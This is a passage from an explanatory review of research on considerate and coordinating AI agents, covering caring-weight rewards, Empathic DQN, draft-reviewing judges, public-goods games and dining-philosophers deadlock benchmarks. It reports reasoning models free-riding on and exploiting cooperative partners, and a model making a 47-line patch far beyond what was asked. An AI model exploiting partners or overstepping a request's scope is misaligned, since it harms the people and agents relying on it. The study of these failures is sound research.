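$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues}\\[2pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ ends the task}\end{cases}$$

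Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $F(s')$ measures how well the others can expect to do in the situation the agent leaves behind. The researchers call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients". When $\alpha_1=1$, $\alpha_2$ plays the same role as $w$.

The agent may not know exactly what the others value, so it works with several possible value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$. The paper offers three ways to combine them:

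- **Expected return:** $F(s')=\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$, the average over the possibilities.
- **Worst case:** $F(s')=\min_V V(s')$, the lowest value that has any chance of being the true one.
- **Harm only:** $F(s')=\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation. The agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

The choice of formula can change the plan. Suppose the partner is equally likely to lose nothing or 16 if the robot takes the shortcut. The average loss is still 8, so under the first formula the robot switches to the detour at $w=0.375$, as before. Under the worst-case formula it switches at 3/16, or about 0.19. Suppose there is also a third plan, which is worth 6 to the robot and benefits the partner by 5. Under the first formula, this plan scores higher than both others once $w$ exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31. Under the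 harm-only formula it never scores higher than the detour, because that formula doesn't count benefits to the partner.

One of the paper's experiments shows the same differences. Six agents take turns playing with a doll in a grid world, a simulated floor divided into squares. The first agent decides where to leave the doll for the others. With the expected-return formula, it leaves the doll close to most of them. With the worst-case formula, it picks the spot that is best for whoever has the longest walk. With the harm-only formula, it puts the doll back where it was, because leaving it anywhere else would make things worse for one of them.

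An agent with such a reward might learn to stall, since the loss for harming others comes only when the task ends. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent using the expected-return formula won't stall if every step carries a penalty, rewards are not discounted and the task can be finished.

### Standing in the partner's place

*Be Considerate* assumes that the agent has some idea of what others value. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had earlier tried to do without this by having the agent ask how it would fare in the partner's position. Their method extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from experience. After each move, Empathic DQN

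1. updates its estimate of what actions are worth to itself;
2. constructs an imaginary situation in which it and the partner have swapped places;
3. uses its own $Q$ to estimate what that situation would be worth;
4. averages the two values and trains a second network on the result.

The second network chooses the actions. In symbols, the two training targets are

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

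$$y_{\text{emp}}=\sigma\,y+(1-\sigma)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

where $r$ is the agent's latest reward and $\sigma$ is its selfishness. At $\sigma=1$ the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at $\sigma=0$ it considers only the partner. Since $w=(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, the robot choosing between shortcut and detour would switch when its selfishness fell below about 0.73.

In the first experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right injured the other. An injured cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot had a reason to injure it. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often and learned more slowly, but they eventually found a way to survive without harming it. They had learned from their own collisions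 that being hit is bad, and the swap led them to apply this to the cat.

In the second experiment, a robot and a person could collect nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever collected it, the second 0.9, and so on. Robots that weighted themselves and the person equally produced the most equal division of rewards. Fully selfish robots took many batteries, and robots with a selfishness of 0.25 collected fewer than the person.

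The researchers wrote the hard part, the swap, by hand. It worked even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view, which would be impossible for a real robot with the same sensors.

### When the partner wants something else

Empathic DQN follows the golden rule of treating others as one would want to be treated. This fails when the partner wants something different. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not benefit from being plugged in. Their alternative is the "platinum rule" of treating others as they want to be treated, but an agent must first find out what they want.

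The kitchen experiments in *Be Considerate* show the problems the mistake can cause. One agent cooks, and another uses the kitchen afterwards. The table gives the extra steps for the cook, then for the next user. The "self-projecting" cook uses a variant of an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, which treats the next user as though it had the cook's abilities.

| Task | Ordinary cook | Self-projecting cook | Considerate cook |
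|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, next user can't cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, next user can't cook | 1, next user can't cook | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, next user can't cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, closing the fridge was enough regardless of who used the kitchen next. In the cookie task, both thoughtful cooks turned on the oven for the next user, which saved that user two steps. The two cooks acted differently in the peanut task, where the next user had an allergy and needed a disinfected kitchen. Disinfecting took two steps, but the self-projecting cook only did a one-step clean because that would have been enough for itself. In the salt task, the self-projecting cook, which was tall, put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter user took longer to reach it.

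The considerate cook got these cases right because the researchers had given it the next user's true values. The experiment shows how much accurate information about a partner helps, but not how an agent would get it.

Giving the partner's losses more weight is a poor substitute for estimating them accurately. If the robot estimates that the shortcut costs its partner 2, when the true cost is 8, it scores the shortcut at $10-2w$ and takes it unless $w$ is above 1.5. Even a robot that weights its partner's losses equally with its own ($w=1$) will therefore do the harm. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the first can learn where its empathy fails.

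### Who sets the weight

In another experiment in *Be Considerate*, two agents in turn had to build a box in a factory with only one key. With $\alpha_2=0$, the first agent left with the key and the second couldn't build anything. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, the first agent returned the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. As $\alpha_2$ rose further, it began bringing extra materials to the factory for the second agent. This took so much effort that the two agents' average reward fell.

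The paper's garden example shows how a high weight can do this. Agent 1 and then agent 3 walk to an exit, and the shortest route crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 with each crossing. If agent 1 gives agent 2 no weight, it walks across. At a weight of 1, it goes round. At a weight of 10, it also builds a fence to keep agent 3 out. Agent 1 loses 50 by building the fence, but agent 2's loss of 20 now counts as 200. Agent 3 then has to take the longer path too. If all three agents' values are on the same scale, the fence prevents a loss of 20 but causes total losses of more than 50.

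A weight of 1 gives the best total if the robot and its partner measure outcomes on the same scale, but they may not. If the partner's software records the harm from the shortcut as 80 instead of 8, the robot changes its plan at a weight of only 0.0375. A partner that reports its own losses also has a reason to exaggerate them. At $w=0.3$, the robot still takes the shortcut after an honest report of 8, but a claim of 12 lowers the shortcut's score to 6.4 and makes the robot take the detour. The robot therefore needs to check reports of harm as it would check claims of need.

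By default, the designer sets the weight. The designer usually works for the agent's owner, who gains from a low weight, while the partner would prefer a high one. Alamdari and colleagues point out that someone could also use the weight to make an agent deliberately reduce other people's wellbeing. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), discusses how to treat a group fairly. An agent could maximise the prospects of whoever would be worst off, give larger weights to people with lower expected returns, or use a voting method to combine the values of people within a subgroup. Someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group, and the paper reports no new experiments.

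Any finite weight also allows a large enough gain to the agent to outweigh harm to its partner. At $w=1$, the agent would accept a loss of 900 to its partner for a gain of 1,000 to itself. A designer who finds some harms unacceptable whatever the gain should forbid them separately, for instance with a shield, and use the weight only for the other harms.

### Judging a draft before carrying it out

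In the grid worlds, the criterion shaped the policy during training, and the trained agent had no separate review step. With a language-model agent, another program can read the written draft and replace it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, published a system of this kind in September 2026. Most world models predict what the environment will do next. This one predicts whether a draft will help with the task, in a procedure called EditAct:

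1. The agent writes its reasoning and a draft action.
2. The Action Judge reads the task, the history and the draft, and gives the draft one of three labels. A *critical* draft closes an important gap, an *exploratory* one reduces uncertainty, and a *noisy* one makes little progress, repeats earlier work, breaks a constraint or heads in a wrong direction.
3. If the draft is critical or exploratory, the agent carries it out unchanged.
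4. If the draft is noisy, a step called State Revision replaces both the reasoning and the action.
5. The system carries out the chosen action in the real environment and adds it to the history, along with its reasoning and the actual result.

The system replaces the reasoning as well as the action to prevent what the researchers call task-state contamination. If it replaced only the action, an unsupported assumption in the reasoning would stay in the agent's context, and the agent might come to treat it as fact.

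To train the judge, the researchers had a language model look back over successful runs and label each step. The judge saw only what the agent had known before the step, so it had to learn to predict the label. For revision, they kept only examples in which the new action had led to real progress.

On 3,000 test decisions, the judge scored 70.5% on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights each label equally. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9%. The review also raised agents' average scores across six benchmarks in web search, command-line tasks and software engineering, from 28.5 to 41.8 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and from 42.2 to 48.8 for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Drafting three actions at each step and letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro pick the best raised the scores less, to 35.1 and 45.4.

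The even stronger Qwen3.5-Plus gained 8.6 points on a web-search benchmark but little on command-line and software tasks. The researchers suspect the reviewer was too weak for the agent it was reviewing.

Each review takes time. In the web-search training data, 60% of the steps were noisy. At that rate, an agent taking 100 steps would need 100 judgments and 60 revisions, which may be acceptable in an hour-long search but not at a corridor entrance. Training can replace some of this review. Training the 35B agent on runs that the reviewer had corrected improved its scores by 4.5 to 6.4 points on three benchmarks with no reviewer present, a larger gain than from training it on its own successful runs. But when the agent runs without a reviewer, the designer no longer has a separate verdict to inspect.

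### Review by the same model or another

Sun and colleagues also varied who did the reviewing and what the reviewer could do. The agent is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B throughout the table, and higher scores are better.

| Review | Web search (BrowseComp) | Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Building software (Doc2Repo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| The agent's own model | 39.3 | 30.7 | 44.4 |
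| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.4 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Trained reviewer | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Trained reviewer, revising drafts at random | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| Trained reviewer, giving advice only | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Trained judge, agent tries again by itself | 36.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |

Letting the model review its own drafts was worse than no review on two of the three benchmarks. This can happen when a reviewer spoils more good drafts than it fixes bad ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts are bad. A reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the agent might fix 2 of them but spoil 5 of the 90 good ones, leaving 13 bad actions. A reviewer that fixed 8 and spoiled 5 would leave 7.

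The reviewer doesn't have to be a different model. The best and worst reviewers in the table both started as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but the best one was trained for the job. That training made the difference, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied many of the examples. For a designer who can't train a reviewer, using a stronger model is the next best choice in the table.

Scores rose by 6.1 to 11.2 points when the reviewer rewrote the agent's draft, but by only 0.4 to 2.2 points when it just told the agent what to reconsider. The agent may have understood the advice and still been unable to write a better plan. However, when the reviewer rewrites the draft, any mistakes it makes go unchecked before the agent acts.

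The judge's criterion is progress on the task, not the partner's welfare. If a household robot were told to clear a desk, efficiently shredding the owner's important papers could count as critical. To protect the owner, the designer would have to train the judge on how each action affected people, or instruct it to consider those effects.

### When a second look makes an agent less cooperative

A general instruction to reflect may even leave the partner worse off. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* with a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a group project. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player who contributes 100 gets only 50 of that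 back, so each player always earns more by keeping the points.

OpenAI's GPT-4o played a single round without knowing the others' choices and contributed in 96 of 100 trials. The researchers then showed it its first answer and told it to reflect, "consider the outcomes" and respond again. This made it 57.7% less likely to contribute, lowering its contribution rate to about 40%. Having it reason in five or six steps before answering lowered the rate by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33%.

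The researchers also compared models from four companies with counterparts that reason at length before answering. The second game in this comparison is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give 100 points to the other, who receives double.

| Model without → with extended reasoning | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
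| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning, so the table can't show which caused the drop. In the Claude pair, the researchers only switched on a feature, and cooperation hardly changed. The reflection test also used a single model, GPT-4o, and cooperation fell sharply. So reflecting before acting can make a model much less cooperative, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

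Li and Shirado next had groups of four agents play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 contributed more over time and GPT-4o contributed less, until fewer than half of all choices were contributions. An uncooperative agent that reviews its choices can thus change the behaviour of partners that don't review theirs. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in their own group by taking advantage of them, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall.

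*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Every round, each agent also chose to join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other or a group without these sanctions. An agent counted as a free rider in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

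| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five are reasoning models, and all of them contributed less than the other four. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with each higher reasoning setting, so more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. At the high setting, it also swung between generosity and free riding, and it earned less per round than any other model. That result and the one for o1-preview come from a single run each.

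The agents' stated reasons matched their behaviour. Models whose cooperation grew over time cited the group's benefit far more often than o1-mini, whose cooperation collapsed. o1-mini more often cited game theory or the advantage of free-riding on others' contributions. It once wrote that because its group had no way to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximise its own gain.

That conclusion is correct if the criterion is the agent's own payoff. The models had no stated goal in either study. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out goals and norms, and the reflection prompt for GPT-4o mentioned outcomes without specifying whose. Many of the models seem to have used their own score as the criterion. With a considerate criterion, the same careful reasoning would lead to contributing. In the four-player game, a contribution lowers the player's own payoff by 50 and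 raises the other three players' combined payoff by 150, so it is worth making if $w$ is above 1/3. In the seven-player game, where contributions grow by only 60%, the threshold is 0.5625 if all seven are in the same group.

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate. Researchers still debate what that result means for people. For language models, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback taught the models to give generous answers when they respond quickly, while reasoning techniques partly descend from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test this explanation. All the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

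### Giving the review a better question

If an open-ended instruction to reflect leads an agent to consult its own score, the obvious remedy is to ask a more specific question, such as "What would follow if everyone did the same?" In the four-player game, each player gets 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if everyone keeps their points. The question leaves out the tempting outcome in which the agent keeps its points while the others contribute.

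The same question helps at the corridor only if the agent applies it to a rule that treats the two robots differently, such as "give way to a robot that is carrying a load", because the robots have to do different things there. The question is also risky among free riders. A player who contributes while the other three keep their points ends up with 50, and each of the others gets 150.

Designers can also prompt the agent to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 coordinated and cooperated more successfully with human players when prompted this way. But prediction alone doesn't give an agent a reason to be generous, and one that correctly expects its partner to contribute can use that knowledge to exploit the partner.

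In a repeated public goods game, an agent could review its draft action by asking what it would gain, how the action would affect each of the other players, and whether they have been contributing too. The last question guards against exploitation. Li and Shirado note that other research has made language models more cooperative by using explicit social incentives or examples in which everyone can gain, but they warn that free riders can easily exploit unconditional generosity.

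### Contemplative prompts

Some researchers look for better review questions in contemplative traditions, mainly Buddhism. Advocates of "contemplative AI" argue that AI systems should adopt four principles. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning and correcting harmful impulses or unintended subgoals. Emptiness means treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality means not regarding oneself and others as fundamentally separate. Boundless care means trying to relieve the suffering of every being.

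In a review, the first two principles mostly concern when to reopen a plan, much like Bratman's override, and the other two supply a criterion for judging it. Taken literally, non-duality sets $w$ to 1, so the robot takes the detour. However, an agent can't learn what its partner wants from any of the four. An agent that blurs the line between itself and its partner could become more likely to assume its partner is like itself, as the cook did with the peanuts.

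So far, the advocates have tested these ideas only as prompts. In their main safety experiment, they gave 100 potentially harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark to GPT-4o, which also graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 59.4 with no added instructions, 64.7 with emptiness, 69.4 with mindfulness, 71.3 with non-duality, 71.6 with boundless care and 74.7 with all four combined. Every improvement except the one for emptiness was statistically significant.

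The grading favoured the contemplative answers, because wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score and the prompts asked for much the same qualities. The comparison also lacked an ordinary instruction of similar length, such as a request to consider who might get hurt. One condition came close, in which the model listed its biases, the potential harms, the ethical issues and the limits of its knowledge, then answered with a reminder to hold its beliefs lightly. It scored 68.9, so fairly plain questions may account for a large part of the gain.

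A Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is more relevant to how an agent treats a partner. The advocates report that contemplative prompts increased cooperation with an effect size, Cohen's $d$, above 7. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results, and 0.8 already counts as large. A value of 7 means that the results with and without the prompt barely overlapped, which can happen when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. This result shows that the prompt reliably changed the model's behaviour in that game, but not that it would do so in other games. An informal replication with three models found that the effect shrank as the models became more capable.

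The more ambitious parts of the programme are still proposals. Its advocates suggest building the principles into a model's architecture, adding them to the list of rules a model uses when learning to criticise its own answers, or rewarding reasoning that displays them. One suggested rule is to pause, check, correct and then proceed. The advocates acknowledge that a model might follow such rules only superficially.

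### A pause before the first token

Another proposal, from 2026, aims to improve how a model begins its answer. Its author argues that a poor first token can send the whole answer in the wrong direction, because a language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and each one influences the next. The author also argues that other methods intervene too late. The proposal therefore gives the model standing instructions to discard its first impulse and reread the request. Before changing any code, the model must also draft a plan, look for side effects, remove anything the user didn't ask for and reduce the rest to the smallest sufficient change.

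In the author's example, a model asked to change one setting from 2 to 1 responds with a 47-line patch that alters other settings and breaks the program. Checking a draft against the scope of the request is a sensible way to prevent this, and would also suit an agent whose unrequested changes might disrupt a partner's work.

It is doubtful that the agent really pauses, because the author says that all the checks happen in a single pass and add almost no delay. A language model does extra reasoning mainly by producing extra tokens, whether or not the user sees them, so an instruction to take a silent pause changes the prompt without giving the model more time. The agent also can't learn anything new about its partner during the pause. EditAct lets an agent finish writing a bad draft and still replaces it before the agent acts, so the agent isn't committed to an action when it produces the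 first token.

The evidence is informal observations from more than 500 working sessions and a piece of software the author built with the method in one session. The author also reports the same effect in models from several companies. Generally good prompting would also work across companies, so this doesn't show, as the author suggests, that the effect is more than the result of good prompting. A fairer test would give the same models the same coding requests in three forms: alone, with one added sentence telling the model to change only what the user asked for, and with the full protocol. If the single sentence prevented as many unrequested changes as the full protocol, the rest of the protocol would be unnecessary.

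## How agents that both wait or both advance get unstuck

Two robots running the same software can get stuck at a corridor even after each has studied the other and reviewed its plan, because both give way. A video posted in July 2024 shows two Waymo robotaxis hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that such caution works well with human drivers who take the initiative, but not when both cars are equally cautious.

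Two robots that follow the same deterministic rule do the same thing whenever they see the same thing. If the corridor looks the same from both ends, their first actions match. The view from each end is then still the same, so their next actions match too. This is why two agents of the same theory-of-mind order get stuck, however deeply they reason.

In a deadlock nothing changes, whereas in a livelock both robots keep changing their plans in response to each other without making progress, like the two order-1 robots that kept switching lanes together. A timer that checks whether a robot has moved will catch a deadlock but miss a livelock, so the designer should check for progress toward the goal or for a repeating pattern.

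*LoopBench* (2025) tests language-model agents on a problem prone to livelock. The agents form a ring, and each picks one of two colours, trying to differ from both neighbours. If all the agents start with red, they all see a clash and switch to blue, then back to red, and so on. In one of the comparison methods, a clashing agent changes colour only with probability 0.3. The chance that exactly one of two clashing agents changes is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42% per round, compared with zero if both always changed.

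### The dining philosophers

The standard puzzle about deadlock began as an exam exercise that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose each one takes the left fork when it is free, then the right one, eats, and puts both down. If all five take their left forks at once, each then waits for a neighbour who is also waiting, so nobody ever eats.

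This kind of deadlock needs four conditions:

- Only one agent can hold a fork at a time.
- Agents hold one fork while they wait for another.
- Nobody can take a fork from someone else.
- The waiting forms a circle.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. Two robots that meet head-on in the corridor form the smallest possible circle, because each occupies the half that the other needs. Backing out removes the second condition.

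If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered of their two forks first, they can't all end up waiting for each other in a circle. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 and one neighbour both have to start with fork 1, so at most four philosophers can hold a first fork. That leaves fork 5 for one of them, who can then eat.

### DPBench

Hasan and BusiReddyGari released DPBench, a version of this puzzle for language-model agents, in February 2026. At each step, an agent grabs its left or right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. An agent that holds both forks eats automatically and puts them down. If two agents grab the same fork at once, the lower-numbered agent gets it. A game lasts up to 30 steps. It counts as deadlocked if every agent holds exactly one fork, or if time runs out before the agents have eaten a target number of meals.

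The table shows how often five agents deadlocked without messages or special advice.

| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random play | 13% | 0% |

Random agents avoided deadlock better than most of the models because they seldom all make the same move. But when all acted at once, random agents ate only 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2.

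Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 (11% to 47%) and random play (5% to 30%) overlap, so random play's apparent advantage over GPT-5.2 could be chance. The gap between random play and Gemini is too large to be chance.

Claude stalled in turn-by-turn games for a different reason. It waited on about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked games, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same setting. The Claude agents alternated between waiting and trying to grab forks that weren't available, and no agent put down the fork it held. Taking turns prevents simultaneous grabs, but it can't help agents that use their turns to wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest using the prompt to discourage waiting, but they didn't test this.

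### What freed Gemini

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, had all five agents act at once, and changed the rules. In the table, fairness is 1 when all the agents eat equally often and falls as their meal counts become less equal.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| One announcement round | 87% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three announcement rounds | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
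| Five announcement rounds | 5% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Prompt to reason about the others | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Prompt to wait at random | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Prompt with a fixed grab order | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |

One announcement round made almost no difference. When identical agents announce identical plans, each learns that there is a conflict but not who will change course, and then they all have to act. Further rounds let them see and respond to each other's changes. With three rounds, agents did what they had announced 76% of the time, which was evidently enough to help them get unstuck. This took four to five times as many model calls per game. The results for three and five rounds differed by one deadlocked game out of 20.

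A record of the previous three or five steps didn't clearly help either, with deadlock rates of 85% and 90%. If every agent remembers the same failures, the record gives none of them a reason to act differently from the others.

The fixed grab order fed the group best but shared the food least equally. Even-numbered agents took their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left, so two pairs of neighbours reached for the same fork first. The lower-numbered agent in each pair gets the fork when both reach for it, so its neighbour can lose every time. Computer scientists call it starvation when the group makes progress but one member never gets a turn.

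Fairness alone is a misleading score. When the prompt left out the goal, all 20 games deadlocked and nobody ate, yet fairness was a perfect 1.

Deadlock also became rarer when the number of agents rose from five to ten. The rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini, from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 13% to zero for random play. For every agent to hold exactly one fork, all must hold the fork on the same side. If each chose a side by coin toss, the chance of this would be 6% with five agents and 0.2% with ten. Adding agents helps only if they vary a little, because ten identical agents would all take the left fork, just as five would. Larger groups also bring other problems, such as more messages.

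Under the same default protocol, deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. They tested the added prompts and the longer discussions only on Gemini, with 20 games each, and zero deadlocks in 20 games is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The results do show that a model that coordinates badly by itself can coordinate well when given one paragraph of instructions.

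### Identical agents meet easily and separate badly

Hayler and colleagues tested whether an agent that knows its partner is an exact copy uses this fact. In their game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal, but this takes 5 points from the pair. She can also switch on a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. For strangers, removing the wall is the best choice because it guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

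GPT-5.2 playing Alice removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information about the animal. It acted as if the two copies shared a convention, although they had none.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of coordination that a pair of identical agents may need. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to take eight targets, without exchanging messages. In one version, an agent could take a target only if its partner chose a different one, so the two had to split up. In the other, both had to choose the same target in the same step. Agents that simply reasoned about the scene succeeded in 97% of episodes when they had to meet and 41% when they had to split up.

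Yuan and colleagues examined three obvious ways to make the agents split up:

- **Labels.** One agent was called Leader and the other Follower. In a test with randomness switched off, the pair never finished, because a label doesn't say which targets belong to whom.
- **Randomness.** If both agents draw from $K$ options with the same probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, they coincide with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. This is at least $1/K$, and equals $1/K$ only when every option is equally likely. With eight targets disappearing two at a time, the chance of four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.
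- **Prediction.** Having each agent predict its partner raised success at splitting up to 73% but lowered success at meeting to 87%. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to meet and only about 30% accurate when they had to split up.

Their own method, Theory of Scene, has each agent work out what every target requires, decide how the whole team should divide the work, and take the share assigned to its label. For instance, both agents can list the targets in the same order, with the Leader taking the first and the Follower the second. The method's success rate averaged 99.6% across splitting, meeting and mixed episodes, compared with 71.1% for prediction. When the researchers removed the step that works out what each target requires, success in mixed episodes fell to 18%.

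The labels matter here because the agents share a rule that uses them. The method also relies on both agents interpreting the scene the same way, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents that reason differently may arrive at different divisions.

### Asking who should go

Identical agents are better at choosing the same thing than at choosing different things, so a designer can give them a question that both should answer the same way. At the corridor, each robot can decide "Which of us should go?" instead of "Should I go?", which the two robots would have to answer differently.

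In November 2026, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek tested this approach in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* Two to six simulated robots on a grid each had to reach a different goal. They exchanged rankings of the goals once. When several robots were competing for the same goal, each separately queried its own copy of a language model about which robot should have it. All copies received the same distances and payoffs and were told that the others were copies. If their answers differed, the robots queried them once more with the candidates listed in reverse order. If the answers differed again, the simulation picked a winner at random.

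In one of the study's examples, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A rule that favours the lower number gives G to robot 1, and the team finishes after 8 steps, when robot 2 reaches H. If both models name robot 2 for G instead, the team finishes after 5 steps, when robot 1 reaches H.

Five of the seven models agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. Gemma 4 12B did best, at 99.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed on only 60.6%. The procedure reduced every model's average finishing time by 0.28 to 2.76 steps compared with the lowest-number rule. The robots failed to finish within 100 steps in 9 of 3,500 trials with the procedure, compared with 37 of 3,500 with the rule.

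The results don't show that this job needs a language model. The robots' prompts already contained the payoff of each agreement, so a short program could have picked the best one and used the lowest number only to settle ties. The study didn't test such a program. The retry and the random draw may also explain some of the drop in failures. In addition, 82% of the conflicts involved only two robots, which makes agreement easier.

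### Newer models and unfamiliar partners

Some of these failures are already out of date. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly on seven of the nine tasks used by Hayler and colleagues. But *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models that write and test a program in advance instead of choosing each move as they play. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate with partners it had never met, and could test the program only with a copy of itself.

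One kitchen layout in the tests requires the players to form a convention during the game. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions averaged 172 points when paired, and those by GPT-6 Astra averaged 155. The best of four earlier training methods averaged 6. Programs by different models also worked together, though weaker models wrote less compatible ones.

When the researchers instead asked for programs that would score highest with a copy of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with separately written partners was larger. A designer whose robots will meet robots running other programs should therefore say so in the instructions. The experiments used simulated cooperative games, so they don't show that such programs would cope with a rival company's robots on a sidewalk.

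### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the agents need | Main cost | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | An agreed order, such as serial numbers | Almost none | Always the same agents |
| Random waiting | Separate sources of random numbers | Waiting time and occasional ties | Each equally often, on average |
| Turn-taking | A schedule, or a record of who went last | Unused turns | Each in turn |
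| Announcement rounds | A working channel and time for several exchanges | Messages and delay | Whoever the discussion settles on |
| Arbiter | A coordinator that all can reach and trust | Queues, and a standstill if it fails | Whoever the arbiter's rule selects |

Few methods work better than fixed priority for two robots from one fleet that seldom meet. Fixed priority becomes unfair when the robots meet constantly, and inefficient when the robot with the lower number has an easy alternative.

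Random waiting needs no agreement about rank, so it suits strangers. If two robots each choose among $k$ equally likely delays, they tie with probability $1/k$. More delays mean fewer ties but longer waits. Suppose the delays are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $k-1$ seconds, one second is enough to see the other robot start, and a tie costs the 40 seconds of a head-on meeting before both draw again. The average time lost before one robot can enter is

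$$T=\frac{\frac{(k-1)(2k-1)}{6k}+\frac{40}{k}}{1-\frac1k}$$

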